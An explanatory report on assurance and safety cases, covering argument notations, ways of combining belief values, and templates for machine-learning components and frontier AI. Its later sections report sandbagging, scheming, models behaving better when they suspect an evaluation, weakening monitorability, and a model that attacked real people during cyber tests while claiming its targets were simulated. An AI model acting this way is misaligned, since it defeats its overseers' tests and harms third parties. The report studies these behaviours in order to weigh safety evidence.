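# Assurance Cases for AI Systems and How Belief Values in Their Arguments Are Combined

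## What an assurance case is and how its argument is built

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated quality in a stated use. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case, and one for resistance to attack is called a security case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), calls for a "reasoned and compelling argument" that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The environment matters because evidence that a car brakes safely on a dry test track does not show that it will brake safely on icy roads.

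Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, points out that standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, mostly require more rigorous activities as the risk grows. They do not specify the properties that the finished software must have, so a company can comply without showing that its product has those properties. An assurance case is meant to give reasons to believe that it does. The standards leave a wider gap for systems that contain AI, because developers build and train them in ways that differ from established software engineering.

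The practice began in hazardous industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and collapsed in 1988, killing 167 workers, there were calls for designers and operators to argue explicitly that their systems were safe. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, industry then presented these arguments almost exclusively as narrative text. Two British groups turned to diagrams in the 1990s. At York, a research project produced the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed further in his doctoral thesis. At Adelard, a London consultancy, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield combined methods for software design faults with methods for hazardous plant in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, then set out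 a general procedure in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998). Adelard's notation is called Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE). Both notations resemble the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, in which a general rule justifies the step from facts to a conclusion.

British law requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms, and Canada's nuclear regulator will not license a plant without one. North American car suppliers write them because their customers require them. Developers of the most capable AI models have adopted the idea since 2024.

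### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the system tolerates the failure of any single component". The top claim is what the whole case is meant to establish. Below it are levels of subclaims, ending in leaves, which are nodes with nothing under them and are usually items of evidence or assumptions. Evidence means test reports, analyses, proofs, inspection records or field data. An evidence node in the diagram is only a pointer to the document.

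The remaining parts explain how the claims are connected. A strategy describes how the supports divide up the parent claim, for instance "argue over all identified hazards". Context defines the claim's terms and where it applies. An assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. An inference rule states that if the supports are true, the parent claim is also true. In Diemert's example, the claim that it will snow in Victoria tomorrow rests on two subclaims, that a storm will arrive and that the temperature will fall below zero. The inference rule is that these two events together create the conditions for snow. Someone can accept both subclaims and still dispute the rule.

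An argument step consists of one parent claim and everything offered directly in its support. Three notations draw this step slightly differently. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the newest of them, Eliminative Argumentation (EA), which was the first to include stated reasons for doubt, called defeaters, in the diagram.

| Part of the step | GSN | CAE | EA |
|---|---|---|---|
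| Statement to establish | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | Claim |
| How the supports bear on it | Strategy (parallelogram), optional | Argument | Strategy, optional, and inference rule |
| Pointer to a document | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Evidence |
| Condition for the step to be sound | Assumption or justification (ovals marked A and J) | Sideclaim | Inference rule or assumption |

The sideclaim in the table comes from Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that a sideclaim records the conditions under which a step is sound, such as the completeness of a list or the fidelity of a simulation. It could logically be an ordinary subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because these conditions are often the main source of remaining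 doubt and reviewers should examine them separately. EA achieves a similar result by making the inference rule a separate node, which writers can support with further evidence or attack with a defeater.

GSN also has two kinds of arrow, with a solid head for support and a hollow head for context. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, from Britain's Ministry of Defence, treats a plain tree of claims as a simplified version of GSN. The choice of notation makes little difference to a reader following the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim.

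In all of them the result is a directed graph without loops. Support has a direction, and a loop would let a claim support itself. Suppose that engineers trusted a detector because it agreed with the labels on the test images, and trusted the labels because the detector agreed with them. The two statements would support each other, but nothing else would support either one. Loops would also interfere with propagation, which has to start at the leaves and work out belief in each parent claim from belief in its supports, step by step up to the top.

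The graph need not be a tree. The GSN standard allows a node to have several parents, so a single test report can support two claims in different parts of a case. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai adopt a stricter definition for AdvoCATE, a NASA editor for such arguments, under which separate goals may not share evidence. They acknowledge that arguments in practice often break this rule, and their tool allows both conventions. Sharing evidence matters because if two claims rest on the same report, an error in it undermines both.

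### A pedestrian detector in two readings

Diemert's dissertation opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving test car while crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The car's perception system had detected an object several seconds earlier, but it did not classify the object as a pedestrian and failed to track her across the road. An assurance case for such a car would therefore need a branch about its pedestrian detector. A very small version of that branch, with invented numbers, is enough to show the central difficulty of this subject.

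Suppose the parent claim is that "in all lighting conditions of its intended use, the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians who enter the car's path." A context node describes the intended use as dry city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Two subclaims support the parent. A belief value, which many authors call confidence, is a number for how strongly someone believes a claim. An assessor gives one subclaim a belief value of 0.9 and the other 0.7. How these values should be combined depends on what the two subclaims are about.

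| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief value 0.9 | The detector stays within the limit by day | Track trials with moving dummies establish that the detector stays within the limit |
| Belief value 0.7 | The detector stays within the limit at night | Replayed road recordings establish that the detector stays within the limit |
| Relation to the parent | The parent needs both | Either one, if true, is enough |

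In reading A, belief in the parent claim can be at most 0.7, the value of its weaker support, because the claim is false if the detector fails at night, however well it works at noon. In reading B, belief in the parent is at least 0.9, because the second test method gives an additional reason to believe something that the first already made likely. The competing methods give different values within these limits.

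The diagram does not show which reading applies. Under the GSN standard, a goal with two supporting goals asserts that the truth of both is sufficient for the truth of the parent. The standard does not specify what follows if only one is true. Drawing two separate strategies does not help, because the standard treats both lines of argument as required and all the support arrows of a step as one indivisible combination. An example argument in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, contains both kinds of step. One branches "over all hazards" and another "over diverse evidence", but both are drawn with the same shapes and arrows, and only the words inside the parallelogram distinguish them. Diemert's formal definition of the graph has the same limit. It consists of nodes, directed edges, and functions that give each node its type, identifier and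 text and each edge its type, so a rule for combining belief has to be added separately.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a real difference between logic and probability. A reviewer using logic joins all the subclaims of a step with "and" and checks whether each is true, in both reading A and reading B. An assessor using probability has to ask why the step has several subclaims, since they may cover different circumstances or approach the same circumstance in diverse ways. In the latter case, belief can increase from the subclaims to the claim they support. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method ignored this distinction, and they no longer recommend it for general use.

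### Belief in a claim and the chance of failure

The example contains two kinds of number that are easy to confuse. The figure of 1 in 10,000 refers to how often the detector misses people, while 0.7 is how strongly the assessor believes the claim about night-time performance. Where belief is a probability, doubt is one minus the belief value, so here it is 0.3. This does not mean that the detector misses three pedestrians in ten. It also does not indicate how bad the true miss rate is if the claim is false, since that rate could be 1 in 9,000, which is a negligible difference, or 1 in 10.

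More evidence can change the belief without any change to the detector. Suppose the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000 and encounters were independent. The chance of 30,000 encounters without a miss would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%. A clean run of that length therefore counts heavily against any rate above the limit. It is not the same as 95% belief in the claim, because that belief also depends on what the assessor thought beforehand and on whether the test was any good.

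Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between internal and external assessment of probability in an assurance case. In an internal assessment, probability is part of the claims. For example, the top claim in some nuclear cases is about the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protection system does not work when needed, and engineering theory is used to derive that figure from lower-level claims. In an external assessment, the claim may contain no probability ("the software is correct"), and the assessor estimates how likely it is to be true. The detector branch combines the two, since its claim includes a failure rate and the assessor adds a belief value to that claim. This is legitimate as long as the two values are not multiplied without a reason. The methods that follow concern external assessment.

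### Where doubt enters

A belief value of 0.7 for night-time performance has to come from somewhere, and the evidence is the obvious place to look for what is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which software testing can mislead:

- the test cases do not capture the safety requirement, or cover too little of it
- the check that decides between pass and fail is itself faulty
- testers depart from the procedure, or test a different version of the software
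- somebody corrupts the results between collection and analysis

For the detector, a faulty check might be a set of images in which the human labellers overlooked the same dark-clothed figures as the detector, which would then get a perfect score. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest splitting the use of evidence into two claims. The first is about what the evidence is, such as "the detector missed none of the 30,000 labelled pedestrians", and the second is about what it means, such as "the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 at night". Most of the judgement is needed to get from the first claim to the second.

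Doubt can also lie in the inference. Hawkins and colleagues note that a writer who places subclaims under a parent claim is asserting that they are enough to establish it, and in safety cases this assertion can rarely be proved. If the parent claim were "the car avoids pedestrians", it could be false even if the car detected pedestrians extremely well by day and night, as the subclaims state, because the car must also track people and brake in time.

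A common special case of this is an incomplete decomposition. A split into day and night may miss dusk, low sun and tunnel entrances, which are also part of the intended use but which the testers may have put in neither group. GSN users often address this with an assumption, such as "all credible hazards have been identified". By definition, an assumption has no supporting argument or evidence, so a method that takes belief values only from the test reports leaves it out unless the assessor gives it a belief value of its own.

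The remaining source is dependence between supports, which belongs to no single node. In this report, independence is the assumption that the truth of one claim, or the failure of one line of evidence, gives no information about another. In reading B, the track trials and the replayed recordings can share a flaw even though they look like separate checks. If one team wrote the pass criteria for both, and wrote them too loosely, both results are wrong for the same reason and the second adds little. In reading A, dependence can instead help a parent claim that needs both subclaims to be true. A detector that does well at night probably does well by day, so learning that one subclaim is true makes the other more likely.

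Writers sometimes state independence assumptions explicitly. In a small example by Denney and Pai about an aircraft battery, an argument from redundancy assumes that the spare battery fails independently of the main one. But a belief calculation also needs independent evidence, and the evidence for both batteries could come from one flawed laboratory even if the batteries fail independently.

### Assurance claim points

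Hawkins and colleagues proposed a way to keep such doubts in view without burying the argument under them. Writers of safety cases, they observed, tended to admit anything with a possible bearing on safety, and the result was large, rambling arguments whose gaps were hard to see. Their remedy is to write two arguments. The safety argument is only about hazards and how the design deals with them. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument, and it attaches to the diagram at assurance claim points, small black squares on the links. (The "point" is a location; nobody awards points.)

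A square can mark three kinds of link. In reading A, a square on the link below the parent claim would lead to an argument that day and night cover all lighting conditions. A square on the link between the night-time subclaim and its test report would lead to an argument about whether the report is trustworthy (right version, correct labels, uncorrupted results) and whether it is appropriate (night roads like those of the intended use). A square on the link to the context node would lead to reasons to think the description of the intended use is correct.

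Each of these arguments must give grounds for the assertion, show that the writers have looked for gaps in their knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because such evidence would barely weaken the rest of the case. In their worked example, a word processor might have corrupted the design document for a hypothetical insulin pump. Nobody has reported such a defect in the program, and even if it existed, tests on the finished pump would reveal any mismatch with the document.

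The current GSN standard includes the device and a rule for placing it. The square for an inference should sit above the strategy, where it covers the whole step. Support cannot be divided among the branches below, so a square on one of them would be ambiguous. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the idea with "operational claim points", which link the design-time argument to a separate one about operation.

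The evidence for the benefits is thin. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer and smaller safety arguments, but only from preliminary experience. They also admit that a large case may have too many links for each to get its own confidence argument, so writers have to choose the links that matter most to risk. Dependence is also awkward to handle in this scheme, because a weakness shared by two branches doesn't belong to either link alone. Hawkins and colleagues leave such weaknesses to the overall confidence argument, where someone has to think to look for them. The final conclusion is a statement of the form "sufficient confidence exists", and the reader has to judge how much doubt is left.

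### Qualitative, quantitative and mixed assessment

A confidence assessment method is any systematic way of judging how far a case justifies belief in its top claim. Such methods are needed in practice. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and the official review found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still lists confirmation bias, writing arguments after the fact and treating safety cases as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice, and expects a better process to help more than new notations or tools.

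Diemert sorts the methods by how they use numbers. Qualitative methods, which use none, include assurance claim points, structured reviews and safety assurance levels. In a structured review, an assessor checks whether the premises and reasoning are acceptable at each step. With safety assurance levels, the writer sets a required level for the top claim, then divides it among the subclaims by fixed rules to determine how rigorous each item of evidence must be.

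The problem of the two readings remains even without numbers. One qualitative proposal marks every claim as true, uncertain or false, and uses truth tables to work out a parent claim's mark from the marks of the claims that support it. Suppose the stronger support for the detector claim is marked "true" and the weaker one "uncertain". The detector claim comes out uncertain if it needs both supports and true if either is enough, so somebody still has to choose which truth table to use.

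In quantitative methods, an assessor usually gives each leaf a number and chooses settings at each step that describe how the supports affect the parent. An algorithm then works upwards to the top claim. These methods differ mainly in their mathematics, which may be ordinary probability, networks of conditional probabilities, or theories that separate ignorance from disbelief. Mixed methods combine the two approaches. In Diemert's own method, Certus, an assessor can record "very high belief" in a claim, and rules written in a small programming language specify how such verbal judgements combine at each step.

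## Published safety arguments for AI systems

Published safety arguments for AI fall into two main families. One covers machine-learning components with a fixed task, such as a pedestrian detector. The other covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, which people use for purposes their developers never listed. Most of the published examples are templates, sketches or demonstrations, so they illustrate how people would argue for safety but are weak evidence that any particular product is safe.

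### Machine-learning components

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process and a set of reusable argument patterns for components in fields such as healthcare, cars and manufacturing. AMLAS applies to offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. Its six stages run in parallel with development. For the detector, they would lead to claims roughly like these:

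| Stage | Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector's part in preventing collisions is to find pedestrians on dry city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour | Owners also drive the car in the rain |
| Requirements | Missing at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians is good enough for the car as a whole | The brakes need an earlier warning than the requirement provides |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Hardly any of them show wheelchair users |
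| Training | The developers chose a suitable type of model and training method | The model has memorised the streets in its training images |
| Verification | The detector meets the requirements on images kept out of training | The test images come from the same few streets |
| Deployment | The detector works as well in the car as it did in the laboratory | The car has a different camera |

The argument needs all six claims, as in reading A of the detector example, and the claims depend on each other. If the team that collected the images rarely filmed wheelchair users, the detector learns little about them and the verification test hardly checks for them. The same gap therefore undermines the data claim and makes the test likely to miss the resulting failures. For a medical model, the same claims would refer to patients, scanners and hospitals instead of streets.

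*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system. AMLAS calls for 34 separate items of safety evidence, even though the component has only one function.

### Arguments about general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so developers make safety arguments about particular harms. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues distinguish three ways to argue that a model will not do something harmful. Developers can argue that the model could not do it even without safeguards (inability), that it could not do it with the existing safeguards (control), or that it could do it but will consistently behave well (trustworthiness).

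These types come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which also includes deference, or relying on the judgement of other AI systems. It rates sixteen building-block arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched an inability argument for a current model. They broke the top claim down into red lines, which are capabilities the model must not have, and said they were not claiming such a case would be sufficient.

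A control argument starts from the premise that the model has the dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues give a simple example about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers cannot remove every relevant text from the training data, so they use human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect, so they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and whoever is responsible for it must decide whether to accept it. They may also have to accept side effects, such as a model more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

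In this argument, one working layer is enough to stop a request, as in reading B, but the second layer adds very little if the same cleverly worded prompt gets past both kinds of training.

A trustworthiness argument must show what a model will do when it has the ability and opportunity to cause harm. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. To extend this result to a claim about real use, a developer needs a sideclaim that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests as only one of its methods, alongside adversarial audits and observation of models in training and use. Other arguments rely on monitors to catch a model's harmful actions in time, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues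 found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

The template by Goemans and colleagues is about cyberattacks. It uses Claims-Argument-Evidence notation and is written for a hypothetical model that a developer wants to release. The table follows one branch from the top claim to a test result and shows the main kind of doubt at each step.

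| Step | Parent claim | Offered in support | Sideclaim | Main kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system poses no unacceptable risk | No unacceptable cyber risk; none from CBRN weapons; none from loss of control | The list covers all major risks, and their sum is also acceptable | Incomplete decomposition |
| 2 | No unacceptable cyber risk | None from conventional attacks; none from novel attacks | Every attack is one or the other | Weak evidence about novel attacks |
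| 3 | None from conventional attacks | The system cannot lift a technical non-expert to a higher skill level in attacking critical infrastructure; similar claims for other attackers and targets | The list includes the easiest ways to cause harm | Incomplete decomposition |
| 4 | It cannot lift the non-expert | It stays below a threshold on tasks about finding software flaws, and on tasks about exploiting them | The tasks and thresholds represent real attacks | Inference |
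| 5 | It stays below the threshold for finding flaws | It does so in automated tests, in automated tests with human help, and in trials with human users | These set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use it | Incomplete decomposition |
| 6 | It stays below the threshold in one set-up | The recorded test result | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Evidence |

At step 2 the sideclaim is true by definition, since an attack is either conventional or not. Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template supports the claim about novel attacks with documents describing the developer's plan for spotting new attacks and its procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters. Harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.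 If the model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw it because other people have copies.

Step 3 is to find the least sophisticated ways to cause serious harm. The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next level up is an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional security experience. The reasoning is that a model that cannot help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. This assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for the model. The list of attacks may also be incomplete because governments keep some methods secret.

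Step 4 requires most of the judgement. The proposed tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To set the thresholds, testers need to know how well people at each skill level do without the model, which they can estimate from experiments or expert opinion. But volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as real attackers. Evaluators under commercial pressure may prefer tasks that the model fails, and scores on separate tasks may not measure what the model can do by combining several abilities.

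The same step is an example of the two-readings problem in a published template. The parent claim requires the model to fail at both finding and exploiting flaws if each is dangerous on its own, but at only one if an attack on infrastructure requires both abilities. Goemans and colleagues describe the threat as helping someone with "discovering or exploiting" flaws, which suggests that the model must fail at both. But they also write that the tasks are adequate if "failure to perform above the threshold in either task suite" removes the concern, which could mean failing at both suites or at just one.

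At step 6, the recorded score may be accurate and still understate what the model can do. The testers may have made too little effort, for example by using poor prompts or leaving out tools that an attacker would add, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which is called sandbagging. The template offers fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of success, as evidence against both. Because this evidence is shared, poor examples may leave fine-tuning unable to bring out an ability that the testers missed or to expose one that the model is hiding. Either failure would probably affect the scores in every set-up and on both sets of tasks, so ten low scores support the top claim much less than ten independent reasons would.

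The argument gives no evidence for two further sideclaims. One is that the tasks and thresholds are the only aspects of the tests that matter. The other is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for an understated score.

Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, when the simplest safety argument was that a model was unable to cause harm. That argument is now much harder to make about cyberattacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during cyber tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack against real people unconnected to the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. A developer of such a model would have to rely much more on arguments about control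 and trustworthiness.

### Why AI evidence is hard to value

Safety cases in older industries usually start from a specification. Engineers know what each part should do, and the evidence stays valid until the design changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways modern AI does not fit this pattern.

Developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of designing them, and may find more once people start using it. A list of dangerous abilities therefore includes only those that people have thought of and looked for so far. Open-ended use makes this worse. The detector's developers can at least describe dry city streets, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every request, every tool users will connect to it, or every attempt to get around its safeguards.

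Behaviour can also change outside the test conditions. A detector trained only on dry roads may make confident mistakes in snow, and a language model may behave differently after fine-tuning or with a different prompt. The calculation about 30,000 encounters without a miss assumed that future encounters would be like those in the test. When they differ, a longer run in the test conditions gives little evidence about the miss rate in the new ones.

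There is often no agreed correct answer to test an AI system against. Lee and colleagues explain that developers in this position tend to argue by comparison, for instance that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Suppose an assessor has a belief value of 0.9 that such a system is no worse than the officials who did the job before. The assessor can't derive a belief value for the claim that the system is acceptable until someone also assesses the officials, and in many such comparisons nobody has ever certified the older system.

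Many companies build products on someone else's model, which the supplier may change without notice. A belief value based on last month's version then has no clear connection to the version customers are using. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements, so that developers revise the case as results come in. This would help developers notice a change, but they would still have to judge which old results remain relevant.

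### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a car part, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

In its own audits, Anthropic tried to measure whether a model had acted on a suspicion that it was being tested, and not just considered the possibility, by looking for signs inside the model that the suspicion had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the score for this, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model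 behave better or worse, or by how much. An assessor needs both the direction and the size of the effect to adjust a belief value.

Two experiments suggest that the direction varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study that took a couple of days, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line in the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 would therefore have looked much more honest in a test it recognised than in one it did not.

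Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied at OpenAI doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain part of the apparent conflict with Fable 5.2, since the added line in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

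Clean test results may be weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose that an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test. If it never suspects one, its chance of getting through 50 independent test runs without misbehaving is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. A safe model always gets through, so a clean result is nearly 200 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Suppose instead, as an extreme case, that the unsafe model suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of those. It misbehaves in only 0.4% of runs overall and has an 82% chance of a clean result. A clean result is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a safe model, which is almost no evidence of safety.

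Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An assessor should therefore discount bad results less than good ones. Apollo Research (2026) expects test recognition to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

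### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, use the name of an engineering method but little of its substance. Their main objection is that a case in safety engineering begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, while frontier cases mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. The argument in these cases is that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find enough of it to prevent release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at its engines are only one part of the argument for its safety.

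Feakins and colleagues also criticise how these cases select hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who would decide. Their example is a GSN argument about CBRN weapons and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They divide the controls for each hazard into those used during development, during deployment and after deployment. They suggest that future work could build on *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). In it, Habli and colleagues propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument about the whole system and its surroundings, for both narrow components and general-purpose models.

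One of their objections is specific to the cyber template, where the claim about novel attacks rests directly on the developer's three documents (a plan, a revision procedure and an emergency procedure), with no argument in between. These documents do not obviously show that the risk is acceptable, and without an explicit argument, a reviewer has no sideclaim to challenge or give a belief value.

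The objection about timing is harder to judge. Goemans and colleagues chose to write about release decisions, but they recognised part of the problem when they said that cases for more capable systems would also help in deciding whether to start or continue training. The comparison with aircraft also has limits, because if developers discover a model's abilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues describe, a record of careful design decisions cannot replace tests of the finished model. Such a record could still give reasons for trust that do not depend on how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test, which is a good reason to include it. Feakins and colleagues have not shown that their structure gives better-founded belief, since their example uses evidence from existing research and does not assess a particular model.

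Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept the danger of "paper safety", where a case is used merely to approve a decision already taken, but blame it on badly done cases. They think a proper safety case is itself a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

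### Who asks for a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, including vehicles, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a notation. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument about the AI system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* notes that the European aviation regulator has issued guidance for machine-learning applications that assist a human. AMLAS is also only guidance.

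For frontier models, company policies have played a larger part. Feakins and colleagues point to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025, both of which include safety cases. AISI began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. The company policies also define levels of capability or safeguards, which resemble the safety integrity levels of older industries. Industry standards usually define integrity levels, but each AI company sets its own. Feakins and colleagues add that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards that engineers in other fields use to derive detailed safety requirements.

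Requiring a safety case does not settle how confident anyone must be in its top claim. Goemans and colleagues used the phrase "no unacceptable risk" instead of a numerical limit because they thought a number would imply more rigour than current methods could provide. They also treat each claim as completely true once it has support. They regard this as a weakness and suggest giving every claim a probability and propagating the probabilities through the argument, as Barrett and colleagues attempted for a frontier-AI case in 2025. Developers and regulators could then discuss how much confidence a decision to release a model requires, and whether it should be as high as in other safety-critical industries.

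## Combining subjective probabilities in one argument step

To carry probabilities from the evidence up to the top claim, an assessor needs a rule for calculating the parent claim's belief value at each argument step from the values of its subclaims and sideclaim. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby treat a belief value as a subjective probability, so 0.7 means the assessor gives the claim a 70% chance of being true. The laws of probability limit the parent's value but do not determine a single rule, because the answer depends on how the subclaims bear on the parent and on each other.

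### Logic first, numbers last

Steps in assurance cases are often inductive, meaning the subclaims strongly support the parent claim, but it could still be false even if they are all true. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for deductive steps, in which the parent must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. For example, a step that splits a claim by hazard needs a supported sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete.

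Each step in the argument splits a claim into parts (decomposition), makes a vague claim precise (concretion), replaces a claim with one about a related property or object (substitution), works out a quantity (calculation) or attaches evidence (evidence incorporation). Bloomfield and Rushby later added another type of step for defeaters that exactly negate a claim.

Reviewers first check the logic of the case, confirming that every branch ends in evidence or an assumption, that no claim supports itself, that each step is deductive, and that the evidence is strong enough for them to accept the claims resting on it. They then search for defeaters, and must show that each one is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt that poses little risk. The case is "indefeasible" when no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield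 and Rushby sometimes put the search for defeaters before the logical check, but they always compute belief values after both.

Assessors accept every claim in the case as true before they calculate anything. The belief values then describe how much doubt remains about those claims. Assessors can use them to compare two arguments, find where doubt is concentrated, or decide how much work they can save on a less critical system. Accepting the claims first is also Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer to Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who showed that many earlier methods can produce implausible results.

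Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessors decide how much doubt is too much for a claim to pass. A reviewer might well refuse to accept the claim about the pedestrian detector's night-time performance at 0.7 and ask for more tests, in which case there would be nothing to combine. The calculations below assume that the claim passed.

### How evidence earns a belief value

Propagation starts at the leaves, where the difficult number is the probability of the claim about what the evidence means, given the claim about what it is. Before estimating it, assessors should ask whether the evidence can tell the claim apart from its negation. One way to measure this comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

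log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is positive when the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, zero when it is equally likely either way, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. Philosophers call this a confirmation measure.

In the earlier calculation about clean test results from AI models, this ratio was nearly 200 when the unsafe model never suspected a test and 1.2 when it usually did. With base-10 logarithms, Good's measure is about 2.3 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

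An assessor who skipped this check could easily overrate the second result. Suppose the assessor already believed with probability 0.9 that the model was safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. A ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to about 11 to 1, or a probability of 0.92. The assessor held almost all of that belief before the tests, even though the final probability makes the claim look well supported.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a result is correct. Engineers have checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that check provides no evidence about whether the oracle handles the new requirements correctly, because it would have gone equally well either way.

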